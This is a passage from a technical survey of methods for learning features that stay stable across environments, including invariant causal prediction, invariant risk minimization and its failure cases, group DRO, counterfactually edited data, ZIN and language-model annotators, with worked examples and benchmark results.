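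Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with experiments that disabled individual genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in these experiments than in ordinary observations, so the empty set failed. Once they accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause, and the method will report it unless a set that excludes it also passes.

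Users don't have to know what differs between the environments, as long as the label arises from its causes in the same way in each one. They can even create environments by splitting one dataset, if they split it by something that isn't an effect of the label, such as an earlier measurement. Groups inferred from a model's errors don't meet this condition, because whether a model is right depends on the label. With only one environment, the empty set of features is stable, so the method identifies no causes.

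The method also identifies no features for process A. Shape passes the test. Colour fails, and so do shape and colour together, because when both are 1, the label is 1 in 92% of cases in one environment and 96% in the other. But the empty set also passes, because the label is 1 in half of cases in both environments. The method reports only features common to every passing set, so it can't report shape. If shape were instead 1 in 50% of cases in the first environment and 80% in the second, the label would be 1 in 50% of cases in the first and 65% in the second. The empty set would then fail, and the method would correctly report shape.

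Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows that when the environments differ enough, the stable sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects. The smallest stable set is the direct causes alone, and adding an irrelevant feature keeps it stable. For this result to hold, any set that contains an effect of the label, and any set that lacks a direct cause, must predict the label differently in at least two environments. Process A meets the condition about effects, because colour's match rate changes, but fails the condition about causes, because nothing changes how common each shape is.

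The condition about causes can fail even when the environments change every cause. If the label depends on its causes through a function that levels off, a large shift in one cause can hide the influence of the others. In Patel's simulations, the overlap between the reported features and the true causes, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.41 when the condition held, 0.15 when it held weakly and 0.03 when it failed. The method became less informative because it reported almost nothing, not because it named the wrong features.

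The guarantee also requires a reliable test, which is hard to design when relations are curved. Patel applied several tests to the true direct causes, which a test with a nominal error rate of 5% should reject in 5% of runs. One natural design rejected them in 49% of runs on linear data, and another rejected them every time. The best design still had error rates of 6 to 9%. Environments that differ a lot are more informative, but they have fewer cases with similar feature values to compare.

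Images pose a more basic problem, because the method chooses from a list of named features. A pixel isn't a plausible cause of the label "bird", and even 30 features can be combined into more than a billion sets. The requirement that errors have the same distribution in every environment is also strict. In the linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise in the label has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so every set of features fails this requirement, including the correct one.

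### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to learn stable features instead of choosing them from a list. They divide a network into two parts. A representation Φ converts the input into features, and a classifier w converts the features into a prediction. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is:

minimize Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, provided that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment

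For the usual losses, the condition means that examples with the same features have the same average label in every environment where those features occur. Colour violates this under process A, because the label agrees with colour 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Changes in the amount of noise around the average don't matter, so IRM can handle the example that invariant causal prediction fails on.

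The objective has two levels, because checking the condition is itself a minimization problem. Every change to the representation would require finding the best classifier for each environment again. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version in practice:

minimize Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ

Here Φ produces the prediction, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The slope shows whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the loss in environment e. If it would, the fixed value w = 1 is not optimal there, and the penalty is positive. Rₑ(Φ) is the loss that ordinary training minimizes. Without it, a network that always outputs zero would minimize the objective, since scaling zero changes nothing. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to Rₑ(Φ).

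The two processes show what each term does. Write the two values of each feature and of the label as −1 and +1, and let the loss be half the squared error. For the pooled data, the best rule that uses only shape predicts 0.5 × X₁, and the best rule that uses only colour predicts 0.7 × X₂. If a feature matches the label at rate r in some environment, then 2r − 1 is its best multiplier there, and a rule with multiplier c has slope c × (c − (2r − 1)). Adding up the two environments gives:

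| Rule | Total loss, either process | Penalty, process A | Penalty, process B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × shape | 0.75 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| 0.7 × colour | 0.51 | 0.0098 | 0 |

The loss is the same under both processes because it depends only on the pooled data, so only the penalty differs. Under process B, the colour rule has the lower training objective at any λ, while under process A the shape rule has the lower objective only if λ exceeds 0.24/0.0098, or about 24. With a smaller λ, training still favours the colour rule under process A, even though the environment labels are available.

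On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in the test environment, where ordinary training scored 17.1%. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to choose settings for IRM but not for ordinary training. When Kamath and colleagues gave both methods random settings and used squared error, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss. But the IRM network that scored best on the training objective did worse on the test than a rule that always outputs zero.

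### What the penalty does not check

The penalty only tests whether scaling all the predictions up or down together would improve them in each environment. A rule can pass this test and still be unstable. Kamath and colleagues show this with a variant of Colored MNIST in which shape matches the label 90% of the time, and colour matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. The next table gives the average label when shape is +1, and the predictions of the ideal version of IRM and of the penalty version with a very large λ.

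| | Average label, environment 1 | Average label, environment 2 | Ideal version | Penalty version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with shape | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Colour disagrees with shape | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The ideal version ignores colour. The penalty version uses colour, and its predictions are a little too strong when the features agree and too weak when they disagree. In each environment the two errors cancel exactly, so scaling all the predictions wouldn't improve them and the penalty is zero.

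This rule also has a lower training loss than the ideal one, so the penalty version learns it instead. In an environment where colour matches the label only 10% of the time, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the ideal version. More environments don't necessarily help. Kamath and colleagues show that the penalty version learns the same rule from any number of environments in which colour fails to match the label less than 28% of the time.

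This example is less damaging than it may look. All three rules follow shape when forced to give a yes-or-no answer, so all three would still be 90% accurate, and only their confidence is wrong. The full effect also didn't appear when Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on images with these match rates. The penalty did about as well as ordinary training, rather than worse.

Finite data cause a separate problem. Even a stable feature will have slightly different match rates in two samples, so a method that requires exact stability may reject every feature. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which the exact penalty version learns the right rule and changed their match rates by at most half a percentage point. The only rule it then learned was to always output zero. A finite λ allows small differences, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

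Even the ideal version of IRM can choose badly when there are two stable features. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which either of two features predicts the label through the same formula in every environment, but one of them is often 0, which carries no information about the label. That feature is 0 less often than usual in the training environments, so it has the lower loss and IRM chooses it. In other environments it is 0 more often, and the other feature would have been better.

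### How many environments are needed

Colored MNIST has only one biased feature, and Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different environments are enough for the ideal version in that setting. With several biased features, a combination of them can look stable even though each one changes.

Suppose that two background features, blueness and brightness, both vary with a standard deviation of 1. Birds average 3 and 1 on them in one environment and 1 and 3 in the other, and non-birds have the same averages with opposite signs. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but the sum averages 4 for birds in both, so it looks stable. If birds average 1 on a shape score with the same standard deviation, a rule based on shape is wrong 16% of the time, while one based on the sum is wrong about 0.2% of the time. IRM would therefore use the sum. In a new environment where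 birds average −3 and −1 on the background features, the sum would be wrong 99.8% of the time.

A third environment can expose the problem. If birds average −1 and 1 there, the sum averages 0 and no longer predicts the label. No other weighted combination of blueness and brightness works equally well in all three environments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) prove the general result in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, the label shifts the averages of several Gaussian features, and the input is an unknown linear mixture of them. Finding a deceptive combination means choosing one weight per biased feature to satisfy one equation per environment. If there are at least as many biased features as environments, a solution generally exists, and some rule that relies on biased features meets IRM's condition with a lower loss than the correct rule. If there are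 more environments than biased features, only the invariant features meet the condition, apart from exact coincidences.

Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a similar guarantee that needs slightly more environments. With 100 features, of which 10 are invariant, their theorem requires about 100 environments and Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem requires 91. Either number is large for a collection of hospitals, and photographs with thousands of background features would require thousands of environments, far too many to collect.

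For nonlinear networks, Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each new environment would similarly remove some wrong solutions, but they couldn't prove it. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that shows why. They draw a ball around the typical biased features of each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all of its examples. The predictor uses only invariant features inside the balls and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor outside them. This difference barely affects the penalty because so few training examples lie outside the balls. With 100 biased features, the share outside can be below four in a million. But almost all the examples from a sufficiently different environment lie outside the balls, and if the biased features reverse their relation to the label there, the predictor is nearly always wrong.

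This theorem shows that the objective permits such a predictor, not that training will find it. A network would have to learn two rules and switch between them at a boundary that almost no training example tests. The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST generalized to a reversed environment. But the proof rules out any general guarantee for nonlinear IRM based only on a small penalty and a low training loss. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the proof to several proposed replacements for IRM.

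### Biases shared by every environment

Extra environments do not help if they all have the same bias. If the match rates are 75% for shape and 85% for colour in both files, neither rule has a penalty, so IRM selects colour because its loss is lower. Likewise, a metal token that every hospital used in the same way would look like a stable and useful feature until some hospital changed its practice.

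*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* makes a similar point about effects of the label, giving the examples of downstream measurements in biology and variables recorded after the outcome in economics. These can predict the label equally well in every environment without helping to produce it.

When environments share a bias but differ in other ways, the choice of method matters. In a variant of process A, colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, but shape is 1 in half of the first file and 80% of the second. Shape alone is stable, and so is the pair of shape and colour, because the label depends on the pair in the same way in both files. Colour alone is not stable, because the label is 1 more often in the second file. Invariant causal prediction reports only the features common to all stable sets, which here means shape. IRM selects for the lowest loss, so it uses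 both features and remains exposed to a change in colour.

Invariant causal prediction gets this case right even though the relation between colour and label did not change between the files. It leaves colour out because shape is enough to explain everything that stayed the same. If shape had been equally common in both files, the method would have reported nothing.

### How different the environments must be

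When environments differ, the amount of data a method needs depends on how much they differ. Zhou and colleagues measure this difference with a number, γ. For each set of values of the invariant features, they average each biased feature within each environment and take the largest gap between two environments for any biased feature. γ is the root mean square of these gaps over all values of the invariant features. For example, if a background score averages 0.3 in one country and 0.7 in another, whatever the animal's shape, and no biased feature has a larger gap, then γ is 0.4.

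The main results concern linear models with Gaussian noise. The inputs have d dimensions, of which k are invariant and d − k are biased. In each environment, the strengths with which the label influences the biased features form a vector with d − k entries. The invariant part is identifiable, apart from exact coincidences, if the differences between these vectors cover all d − k directions, meaning that the matrix of differences has rank d − k. This requires at least d − k + 1 environments, since |E| environments provide at most |E| − 1 independent differences.

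Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same number, one more than the number of biased features. Zhou and colleagues stress that their condition is sufficient but not necessary. Fewer environments can be enough if the biased features vary in a simpler way, for example along only a few directions. In the unidentifiable case, the strengths are the same in every environment and γ is zero.

When the environments do vary in every biased direction, the critical number of examples per environment is

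n\* = C × k(d − k) / (|E|γ²)

where C depends on the noise and on how evenly the differences are spread. The product k(d − k) is the number of quantities needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. With fewer than half of n\* examples, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than twice n\*, some method has an error that shrinks as the data grow. Doubling the number of environments halves n\*, while doubling γ divides it by four. A few very different hospitals can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

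Zhou and colleagues varied γ in simulated data and measured the share of the selected features that were truly invariant. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased this share from 0.20 to 1.0. By default, their simulations have 20 features, 4 of them invariant, so choosing four features at random would also average 0.20. In separate comparisons, ten times as many examples raised the share from 0.70 to 1.0, and a tenfold stronger signal raised it from 0.75 to 0.93.

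These simulations normally used four environments, although the rank condition would require 17. The formula for n\* doesn't strictly apply to them either, because it assumes variation in all 16 biased directions, which four environments can't provide. The score was probably perfect because each simulated feature was either entirely invariant or entirely biased, so a method only had to choose among 4,845 sets of four features, rather than among all possible weighted combinations. Tabular data with named columns may resemble this easier problem, but pixel data doesn't.

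γ is also limited as a diagnostic because it is the largest gap for any single feature. It can be high even if some combination of biased features, such as the sum of blueness and brightness, never changes. Zhou and colleagues use a related score based on each feature's correlation with the label, and suggest computing it on the features a network has learned. If the score is low, they recommend collecting data from more varied environments before blaming the algorithm.

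### Enough data, but no fast algorithm

Identifiability means that enough data determine the answer, but computing it may still take too long. Zhou and colleagues show that this can happen even with two environments and one invariant direction.

Their proof starts from a problem in which a label depends on one hidden combination of a few features out of many. An exhaustive search can find the combination from a moderate amount of data, but they assume that no algorithm can find it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They then add one biased feature, which is the label multiplied by a different number in each environment, plus noise. The hidden combination is now the invariant direction. Any polynomial-time method that recovered it from the two environments would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption.

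The assumption resembles a well-known conjecture about finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it follows from that conjecture, so their result is conditional on the assumption.

In this construction, the biased feature is easy to spot because its relation to the label differs visibly between the environments. Finding the combination that predicts the label is hard, but it would be just as hard with a single environment and no biased feature. The result therefore shows that environment labels don't remove the difficulty of finding a well-hidden pattern, not that separating biased from invariant features is hard once both are known.

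A milder version of the gap appeared in simulations, where the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Checking every set of four features is easy with 20 features, but with 1,000 there are about 41 billion sets. Zhou and colleagues also list conditions that make the problem tractable. For instance, if the invariant and biased features are uncorrelated within each environment, a method can test features one at a time and discard those whose correlation with the label changes between environments.

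### When two extra environments are enough

The requirement of d − k + 1 environments seems to conflict with two recent theorems. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) proves that one base environment and two others can identify an entire causal diagram with any number of variables, even if the causal functions are curved. The proof assumes Gaussian noise whose scale changes between environments. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) reaches the same conclusion without assuming Gaussian noise.

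The argument is easiest to follow for two variables, with X₁ → X₂. Each environment has its own noise, but the function that turns noise into data is the same everywhere. The slope of the data's log probability density with respect to X₂ depends on both the noise and the function. Subtracting the slope in another environment from the slope in the base environment removes one part of the function's contribution. Doing this for both extra environments and dividing one difference by the other removes the rest. This ratio depends only on the noise in X₂, so it is independent of X₁. The corresponding ratio for X₁ depends on both noise terms and is not independent of X₂, so testing for independence shows which variable comes first.

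The theorems differ in what they assume and in what they set out to find:

| | What the data contain | What must change between environments | What must stay the same | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Named features | The relation to the label of every set that has an effect of the label or lacks a direct cause | How the label arises, including its noise | No fixed number |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | An unknown linear mixture of features | How the label relates to the biased features | How the label relates to the invariant features | One more than the number of biased features |
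| Zhou and colleagues | An unknown linear mixture of features | How strongly the label influences the biased features, in every direction | How the label depends on the invariant features | d − k + 1 are sufficient |
| Montagna and Locatello | The causal variables themselves | The noise in every variable | The causal functions | Three, including the base |

The number is smaller partly because Montagna and Locatello start with the causal variables already separated. Three variables allow only 25 diagrams without loops, whereas two biased features can be combined with any pair of weights, and each combination could be deceptive. Montagna and Locatello's method also uses the full shape of the distribution in each environment, while the linear theorems of Rosenfeld and colleagues use only the requirement that one classifier be optimal everywhere.

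Another reason is that Montagna and Locatello's theorem requires the noise in every variable, including the label, to change between environments. Invariant causal prediction and Patel's theorem require the label's noise to stay the same, so no set of environments can meet both requirements. Processes A and B don't fit Montagna and Locatello's theorem, because their variables are binary and only one match rate changes. Two environments are still enough to tell the processes apart, because there is only one biased feature.

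Montagna and Locatello also assume that no hidden variable influences two of the observed ones and that the noise can be recovered exactly from the data. They tested their method only on simulated data. They show how to detect that some noise terms haven't changed, but leave open how much of the diagram is identifiable in that case.

Three hospitals with very different patients and equipment could conceivably meet these conditions for a table of blood pressure, age and diagnosis. For X-rays, someone would first have to extract the lesion and the metal token from the pixels as separate variables. If a network learns to do this from the same three hospitals, it may again need one more environment than there are biased features.

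## The view that people must supply side information

Someone who already knows that the metal token is misleading can mark the scans that show it and train a network to do well on scans both with and without it, so they don't need data from dozens of hospitals. These marks are side information, which is anything people know about an example or a task beyond the input and the label.

Some kinds of side information require more knowledge than others. An annotator who labels groups has to know which feature is biased, while one who edits examples only has to know what makes a label correct. Cameras and databases can record variables such as time and place without an annotator, but somebody still has to know how those variables relate to the label.

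### Group labels

A group label states which combination of class and biased feature an example shows. The Waterbirds images, for instance, fall into four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it can neglect a small group. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over f: max over groups g of (average loss of f on group g)

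Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) do this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by giving each group a weight. During training, the weights of groups with a high loss grow, and each example influences the network in proportion to its group's weight. The network doesn't see group labels when it makes predictions.

In the pool from processes A and B, how an annotator groups the images determines which rule group DRO selects, even though the images are the same. If the annotator groups them by class and colour, the rule that follows colour is always wrong in the groups where colour and label disagree, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The rule that follows shape is right 75% of the time in every group, so group DRO selects it. If the annotator groups the images by class and shape instead, the colour rule is right 85% of the time in every group and the shape rule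 has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, so group DRO selects the colour rule.

Group DRO also needs a safeguard against memorizing. Only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show waterbirds on land, and a large network can memorize all of them. Every group then has almost no training loss, which leaves nothing for the method to correct. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, group DRO without such a safeguard had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues penalized large network weights much more heavily than usual, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

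The next table gives each method's worst-group test accuracy after tuning. The middle method samples every group equally often. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the biased feature is gender. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the biased feature is the presence of a negation such as "never".

| Dataset | Smallest training group | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
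|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 waterbirds on land | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 blond men | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 implied sentences with a negation | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower with group DRO than with ordinary training.

These gains depend on someone naming the biased feature in advance. Doing this for several features quickly becomes difficult because the number of groups is the number of classes multiplied by the number of values of each feature, as *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) explains. With two classes and ten yes-or-no features, there are 2,048 groups, or about two Waterbirds images per group.

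Some groups may also be empty. If no waterbird appears on land, group DRO has no examples of the combination that matters most. In *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) address this case with a second dataset, in which annotators have labelled the biased feature but not the class. They use it to train a network that separates information about the biased feature from everything else in the image. They then use this network to remove that information from the original training images, and train a classifier on the result. They point out that demographic attributes are often easier to obtain than class labels, for example from census data. The method assumes that class and biased feature are nearly unrelated in the second dataset, which nobody can check from that dataset because it has no class labels.

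### Edited pairs

An editor can break a correlation without knowing it exists. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to rewrite film reviews to reverse their sentiment. The editors had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. An editor might turn "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raise the rating from 3 stars to 8.

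Suppose "horror" appears mostly in negative reviews. Editors have no reason to remove it, so each review that contains it gains a copy with the same word and the opposite label. In the combined data, the word appears equally often with each label. In the edited reviews alone, the original correlation is reversed, so training only on them would produce the opposite bias.

Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) and BERT, a pretrained language network, on different mixtures of reviews. Each cell gives accuracy on original test reviews, then on edited ones.

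| Training data | Linear classifier | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original reviews | 80.0%, 51.0% | 87.4%, 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited reviews | 58.3%, 91.2% | 80.4%, 90.8% |
| Both sets | 83.7%, 87.3% | 88.5%, 95.1% |
| About 3,400 original reviews | 85.1%, 54.3% | 90.2%, 86.1% |

Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, training on the combined set lowered scores on original reviews by less than two points and raised scores on edited reviews by 33 and 9 points. The same pool of editors produced the edited reviews for training and testing, so other kinds of text are a fairer test. Across five models and three outside sources (Amazon, Twitter and Yelp), the combined set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

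Editing takes considerable time and money. Editors spent about five minutes on each review, and the whole study, which also covered sentence pairs, cost $10,778. The edits are also detectable. BERT correctly classified reviews as original or edited 77.3% of the time. A network could in principle learn one rule for original reviews and another for edited ones, although the results on outside text suggest that this was not the main effect.

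Editors need to know what makes a label apply, but they don't have to list the biased features. In the pooled data from processes A and B, an editor who thinks that shape determines the label would redraw the digit and keep its colour. With the edited copies added, colour would match the label exactly half the time. An editor who thinks that colour determines the label would instead recolour the digit, which would make shape uninformative.

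The opposite kind of edit changes a feature that doesn't cause the label, such as a background, and keeps the label. *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* (2022) builds a theory on such edits, which can come from prior knowledge or from data with several environments. This approach doesn't require identifying the causal features explicitly, but it does require prior knowledge that the edits leave them intact.

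### A partition learned from recorded variables

Many datasets come with variables that nobody collected to remove bias, such as the date of a sale or the coordinates of a satellite image. Lin and colleagues call such a variable Z, and their method, ZIN, uses it to infer environments. A function ρ takes Z and divides each example's membership among K environments. A photograph taken at noon might belong 90% to the first environment and 10% to the second. The objective is:

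minimize over Φ and w, maximize over ρ and w₁, …, w_K:

R(w, Φ) + λ × Σₖ [Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ)]

As in invariant risk minimization, Φ extracts features and w turns them into a prediction. R is the average loss on all the data, and Rₖ is the part of that loss from environment k. Each wₖ is a classifier that uses the same features as w but only needs to work in environment k. The bracket measures how much wₖ improves on w. If the features have the same relation to the label in every environment, no wₖ can improve on w and the penalty is zero.

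The search for ρ maximizes the penalty, which exposes any unstable feature that Φ has extracted. Training then adjusts Φ to reduce the penalty. The search does not make every feature look unstable, because ρ depends only on Z.

The next table compares different choices of Z for the two processes. It gives the lowest possible loss for each choice of features and the largest possible penalty, both in bits. In the third and fourth columns, Z records which of the two files an example came from. In the last column, Z is the label itself.

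| Features used | Loss | Penalty, Z = file, process A | Penalty, Z = file, process B | Penalty, Z = label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.811 | 0 | 0.0097 | 0.811 |
| Colour | 0.610 | 0.0144 | 0 | 0.610 |
| Both | 0.511 | 0.0123 | 0.0056 | 0.511 |

With λ = 30 and Z = file, shape has the lowest total under process A, at 0.81, compared with 0.88 for both features together and 1.04 for colour. Under process B, colour has the lowest total, at 0.61. The same method therefore chooses correctly in both cases when the file is recorded.

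If Z is the label, one inferred environment can contain all the examples labelled 0 and the other all those labelled 1. Each specialist then always predicts the same label and has zero loss, so the penalty equals the whole loss of the shared classifier. The total is 1 + λ times that loss, so it is lowest for the features that ordinary training would choose. The same happens if ρ can use inputs and labels together, or the identity of each example, because it can then reproduce the division by label.

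A partition computed from the inputs alone fails for another reason. A classifier that uses every feature already has all the information in the partition, so specialists can't improve on it. Using every feature carries no penalty and has the lowest loss, so the result is again ordinary training.

### The two conditions

Lin and colleagues state the condition on Z in terms of H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once X is known. For the usual classification loss, H(Y | X) is also the lowest loss a classifier can achieve from X.

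1. Z adds nothing about the label once the invariant features Xᵥ are known: H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xᵥ) for every partition ρ.
2. Z exposes every biased feature: for each biased feature Xₛ, some partition gives H(Y | Xₛ) − H(Y | Xₛ, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, where C is a constant above zero.

They prove that ZIN selects exactly the invariant features when both conditions hold and λ lies in a suitable range. They also assume that classifiers are flexible enough to come close to the lowest possible loss, that every feature carries some information about the label that the others lack, and that adding a feature to an unstable one never removes the penalty completely.

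Both conditions are also necessary under similar assumptions. If the first fails, some partition makes the invariant features look unstable. They then carry a penalty, and with a large enough λ another set of features has a lower total. If the second fails, some biased feature looks stable in every partition. Adding it to the invariant features reduces the loss without adding a penalty, so the method includes it.

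A simulation with map coordinates illustrates both failures. The invariant feature matched the label 80% of the time, and the reliability of the biased feature changed only from south to north. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2% when Z was the north–south coordinate. It was 16.8%, about the same as for ordinary training, when Z was the east–west coordinate, which does not reveal the change in reliability. Using the inputs as Z gave 26.0%. Using inputs and labels together gave 58.9%, higher than expected from the exact theory but close to the 58.7% for environment inference, in which the division can also depend on the labels.

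### Experiments with faces, houses and satellites

Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on CelebA with a different task, recognising a smile. They selected the images so that gender predicted smiling in training but not reliably in testing. They gave ZIN annotations of up to seven other attributes, such as youth, eyeglasses and blond hair, but no gender labels.

| Method | Worst-case test accuracy |
|---|---|
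| Ordinary training | 47.6% |
| Environment inference | 50.5% |
| ZIN, one attribute | 47.6% |
| ZIN, four attributes | 63.5% |
| ZIN, seven attributes | 67.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization, true environments | 75.0% |

One attribute was evidently too little to expose the bias, as expected from the second condition. The first condition may not hold exactly, because one of the seven attributes was high cheekbones. A smile raises the cheeks, so that annotation could partly be an effect of the label. Even if so, the gain over ordinary training was still almost 20 points.

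For house prices, Z was the year of construction. The researchers adjusted prices for the typical level of each construction year, then trained on houses built up to 1950 and tested on newer ones. ZIN's worst-case squared error was 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ordinary training and 0.68 for invariant risk minimization with ten-year periods as environments. Giving environment inference the year as another input did not help.

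The satellite task was to identify land cover, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy with latitude and longitude as Z, and 62.5% with climate variables. Environment inference, which uses no recorded variable, scored 64.8%, and ordinary training scored 58.3%. The choice of Z therefore mattered more on this task than whether the method had one. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two ZIN scores to the first condition, because climate itself helps predict whether land is, say, grassland. Location surely predicts land cover too, but this does no harm if it adds no predictive information beyond the invariant features.

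### Whether anyone can check the conditions

Chen and colleagues object that nobody can verify ZIN's conditions without more assumptions, and that suitable variables are often unavailable or expensive for graphs. The first condition is indeed circular as a test because it refers to the invariant features the method is supposed to find.

Process B shows that even perfect records of the file can't distinguish a biased feature from a cause of the label. Only shape's match rate differs between the two files, so ZIN classifies shape as biased. But the files would have exactly the same distributions if shape caused the label, the second file's annotators were more careless, and colour copied the finished label 85% of the time. The file would then violate the first condition, because it would affect the label directly.

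Lin and colleagues reply that people often know enough about how the data arose. In the causal diagram, the invariant features should block every path between Z and the label, and Z must not be a direct cause or effect of the label. The location of a photograph may influence which animal appears in it, but an annotator who looks only at the animal will give it the same label anywhere. The annotator's name would be a poor choice of Z because annotators can have different standards. A caption that someone wrote after seeing the label would also be a poor choice.

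This reply requires a different piece of knowledge, which is often easier to obtain. A hospital may not know which pixels are misleading but still know that the same doctors labelled the scans from every machine, using the same definition of pneumonia. Data can sometimes refute such a belief. If every set of features relates to the label differently at different values of Z, then either Z violates the first condition or the data lack an invariant feature. But finding a set that looks stable doesn't prove that Z meets the condition.

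Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, try to replace the first condition with one that users can check. Their method, TIVA, looks among the inputs for features that are independent of the label, and uses them as Z. The argument has two steps:

1. Assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the causal diagram requires it. A feature that is independent of the label then can't be an effect of it, direct or indirect, because effects would be correlated with the label.
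2. In any causal diagram, a variable that isn't an effect of the label adds nothing about the label once all its direct causes are known. If the invariant features are those direct causes, the first condition holds.

The second condition still applies, so the independent features must expose every biased feature. For example, camera brightness might be unrelated to whether a picture shows a bird but affect how well the background colour predicts it.

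Faithfulness is an assumption, and the example of the careless annotators violates it. The file affects how often they make mistakes, but half the labels are 1 in both files, so file and label are independent. The file would therefore pass Tan and colleagues' check and still violate the first condition. If birds were much rarer than non-birds, more mistakes would change the share of images labelled "bird", and the check would detect the problem. Balanced classes, which many researchers create on purpose, can hide it.

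The guarantee also seems to require that the final classifier ignore the independent features. Otherwise, the classifier could use them to tell which inferred environment an example belonged to, and adjust its use of the biased features without a penalty. The proof avoids this problem by adopting the assumption that adding a feature never removes the penalty.

Tan and colleagues tested two versions, one that selects existing features and one that learns new ones, with mixed results. On CelebA, their worst-case accuracies were 45.7% and 60.3%, below the 67.3% that ZIN reached using seven attributes. On land cover, both versions reached about 68.3%, two points above ZIN using location. On house prices, both had lower errors than ZIN.

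### Language models as annotators

Recent methods use trained models instead of annotators. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025), a vision-language model receives text descriptions of a biased feature, such as land and water backgrounds, and infers which description fits each image. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) also automates the choice of feature. It breaks images into concepts, uses them to derive approximate labels for the biased feature, and then applies group DRO.

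Language models can also write edited pairs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) uses SNLI, where the phrase "nobody is" appears 1,784 times in the second sentence of a pair labelled "contradiction" and never with another label. A language model rewrote the first sentence to change the label and left the second sentence, including the phrase, unchanged. The method kept a rewrite only if all the judge models approved it. It produced 14,631 edited training pairs, about twice as many as the 6,664 that Kaushik and colleagues had collected from people.

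A small network trained on these pairs and their originals, mixed with other SNLI data, classified both members of a test pair correctly 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI data was 88.4%, about a percentage point lower than before. The same procedure generated the training and test pairs, so part of the gain may come from the network learning the language model's editing style. *CoBA* (2025) criticises minimal edits for limiting the variety of the data. Its method alters statements of who did what and rebuilds whole texts from them, and it reports better results than minimal edits in most comparisons.

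Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model find the biased features in text:

1. The model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns that are common but not logically necessary for the task. It writes each one as a short program that tests whether a text contains the pattern.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
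3. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern without changing their meaning, and a second model checks the edits. A pattern passes if its removal makes the classifier less confident in the associated label.
4. The programs run on the training set and assign group labels.

On MultiNLI, nine of ten patterns passed the third step for BERT and six passed for RoBERTa, a similar network. Using the resulting groups raised accuracy on a test of misleading word overlap by up to 12.6 points. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the automatic groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, the same as groups based on human annotations of the demographic identities mentioned in the comments.

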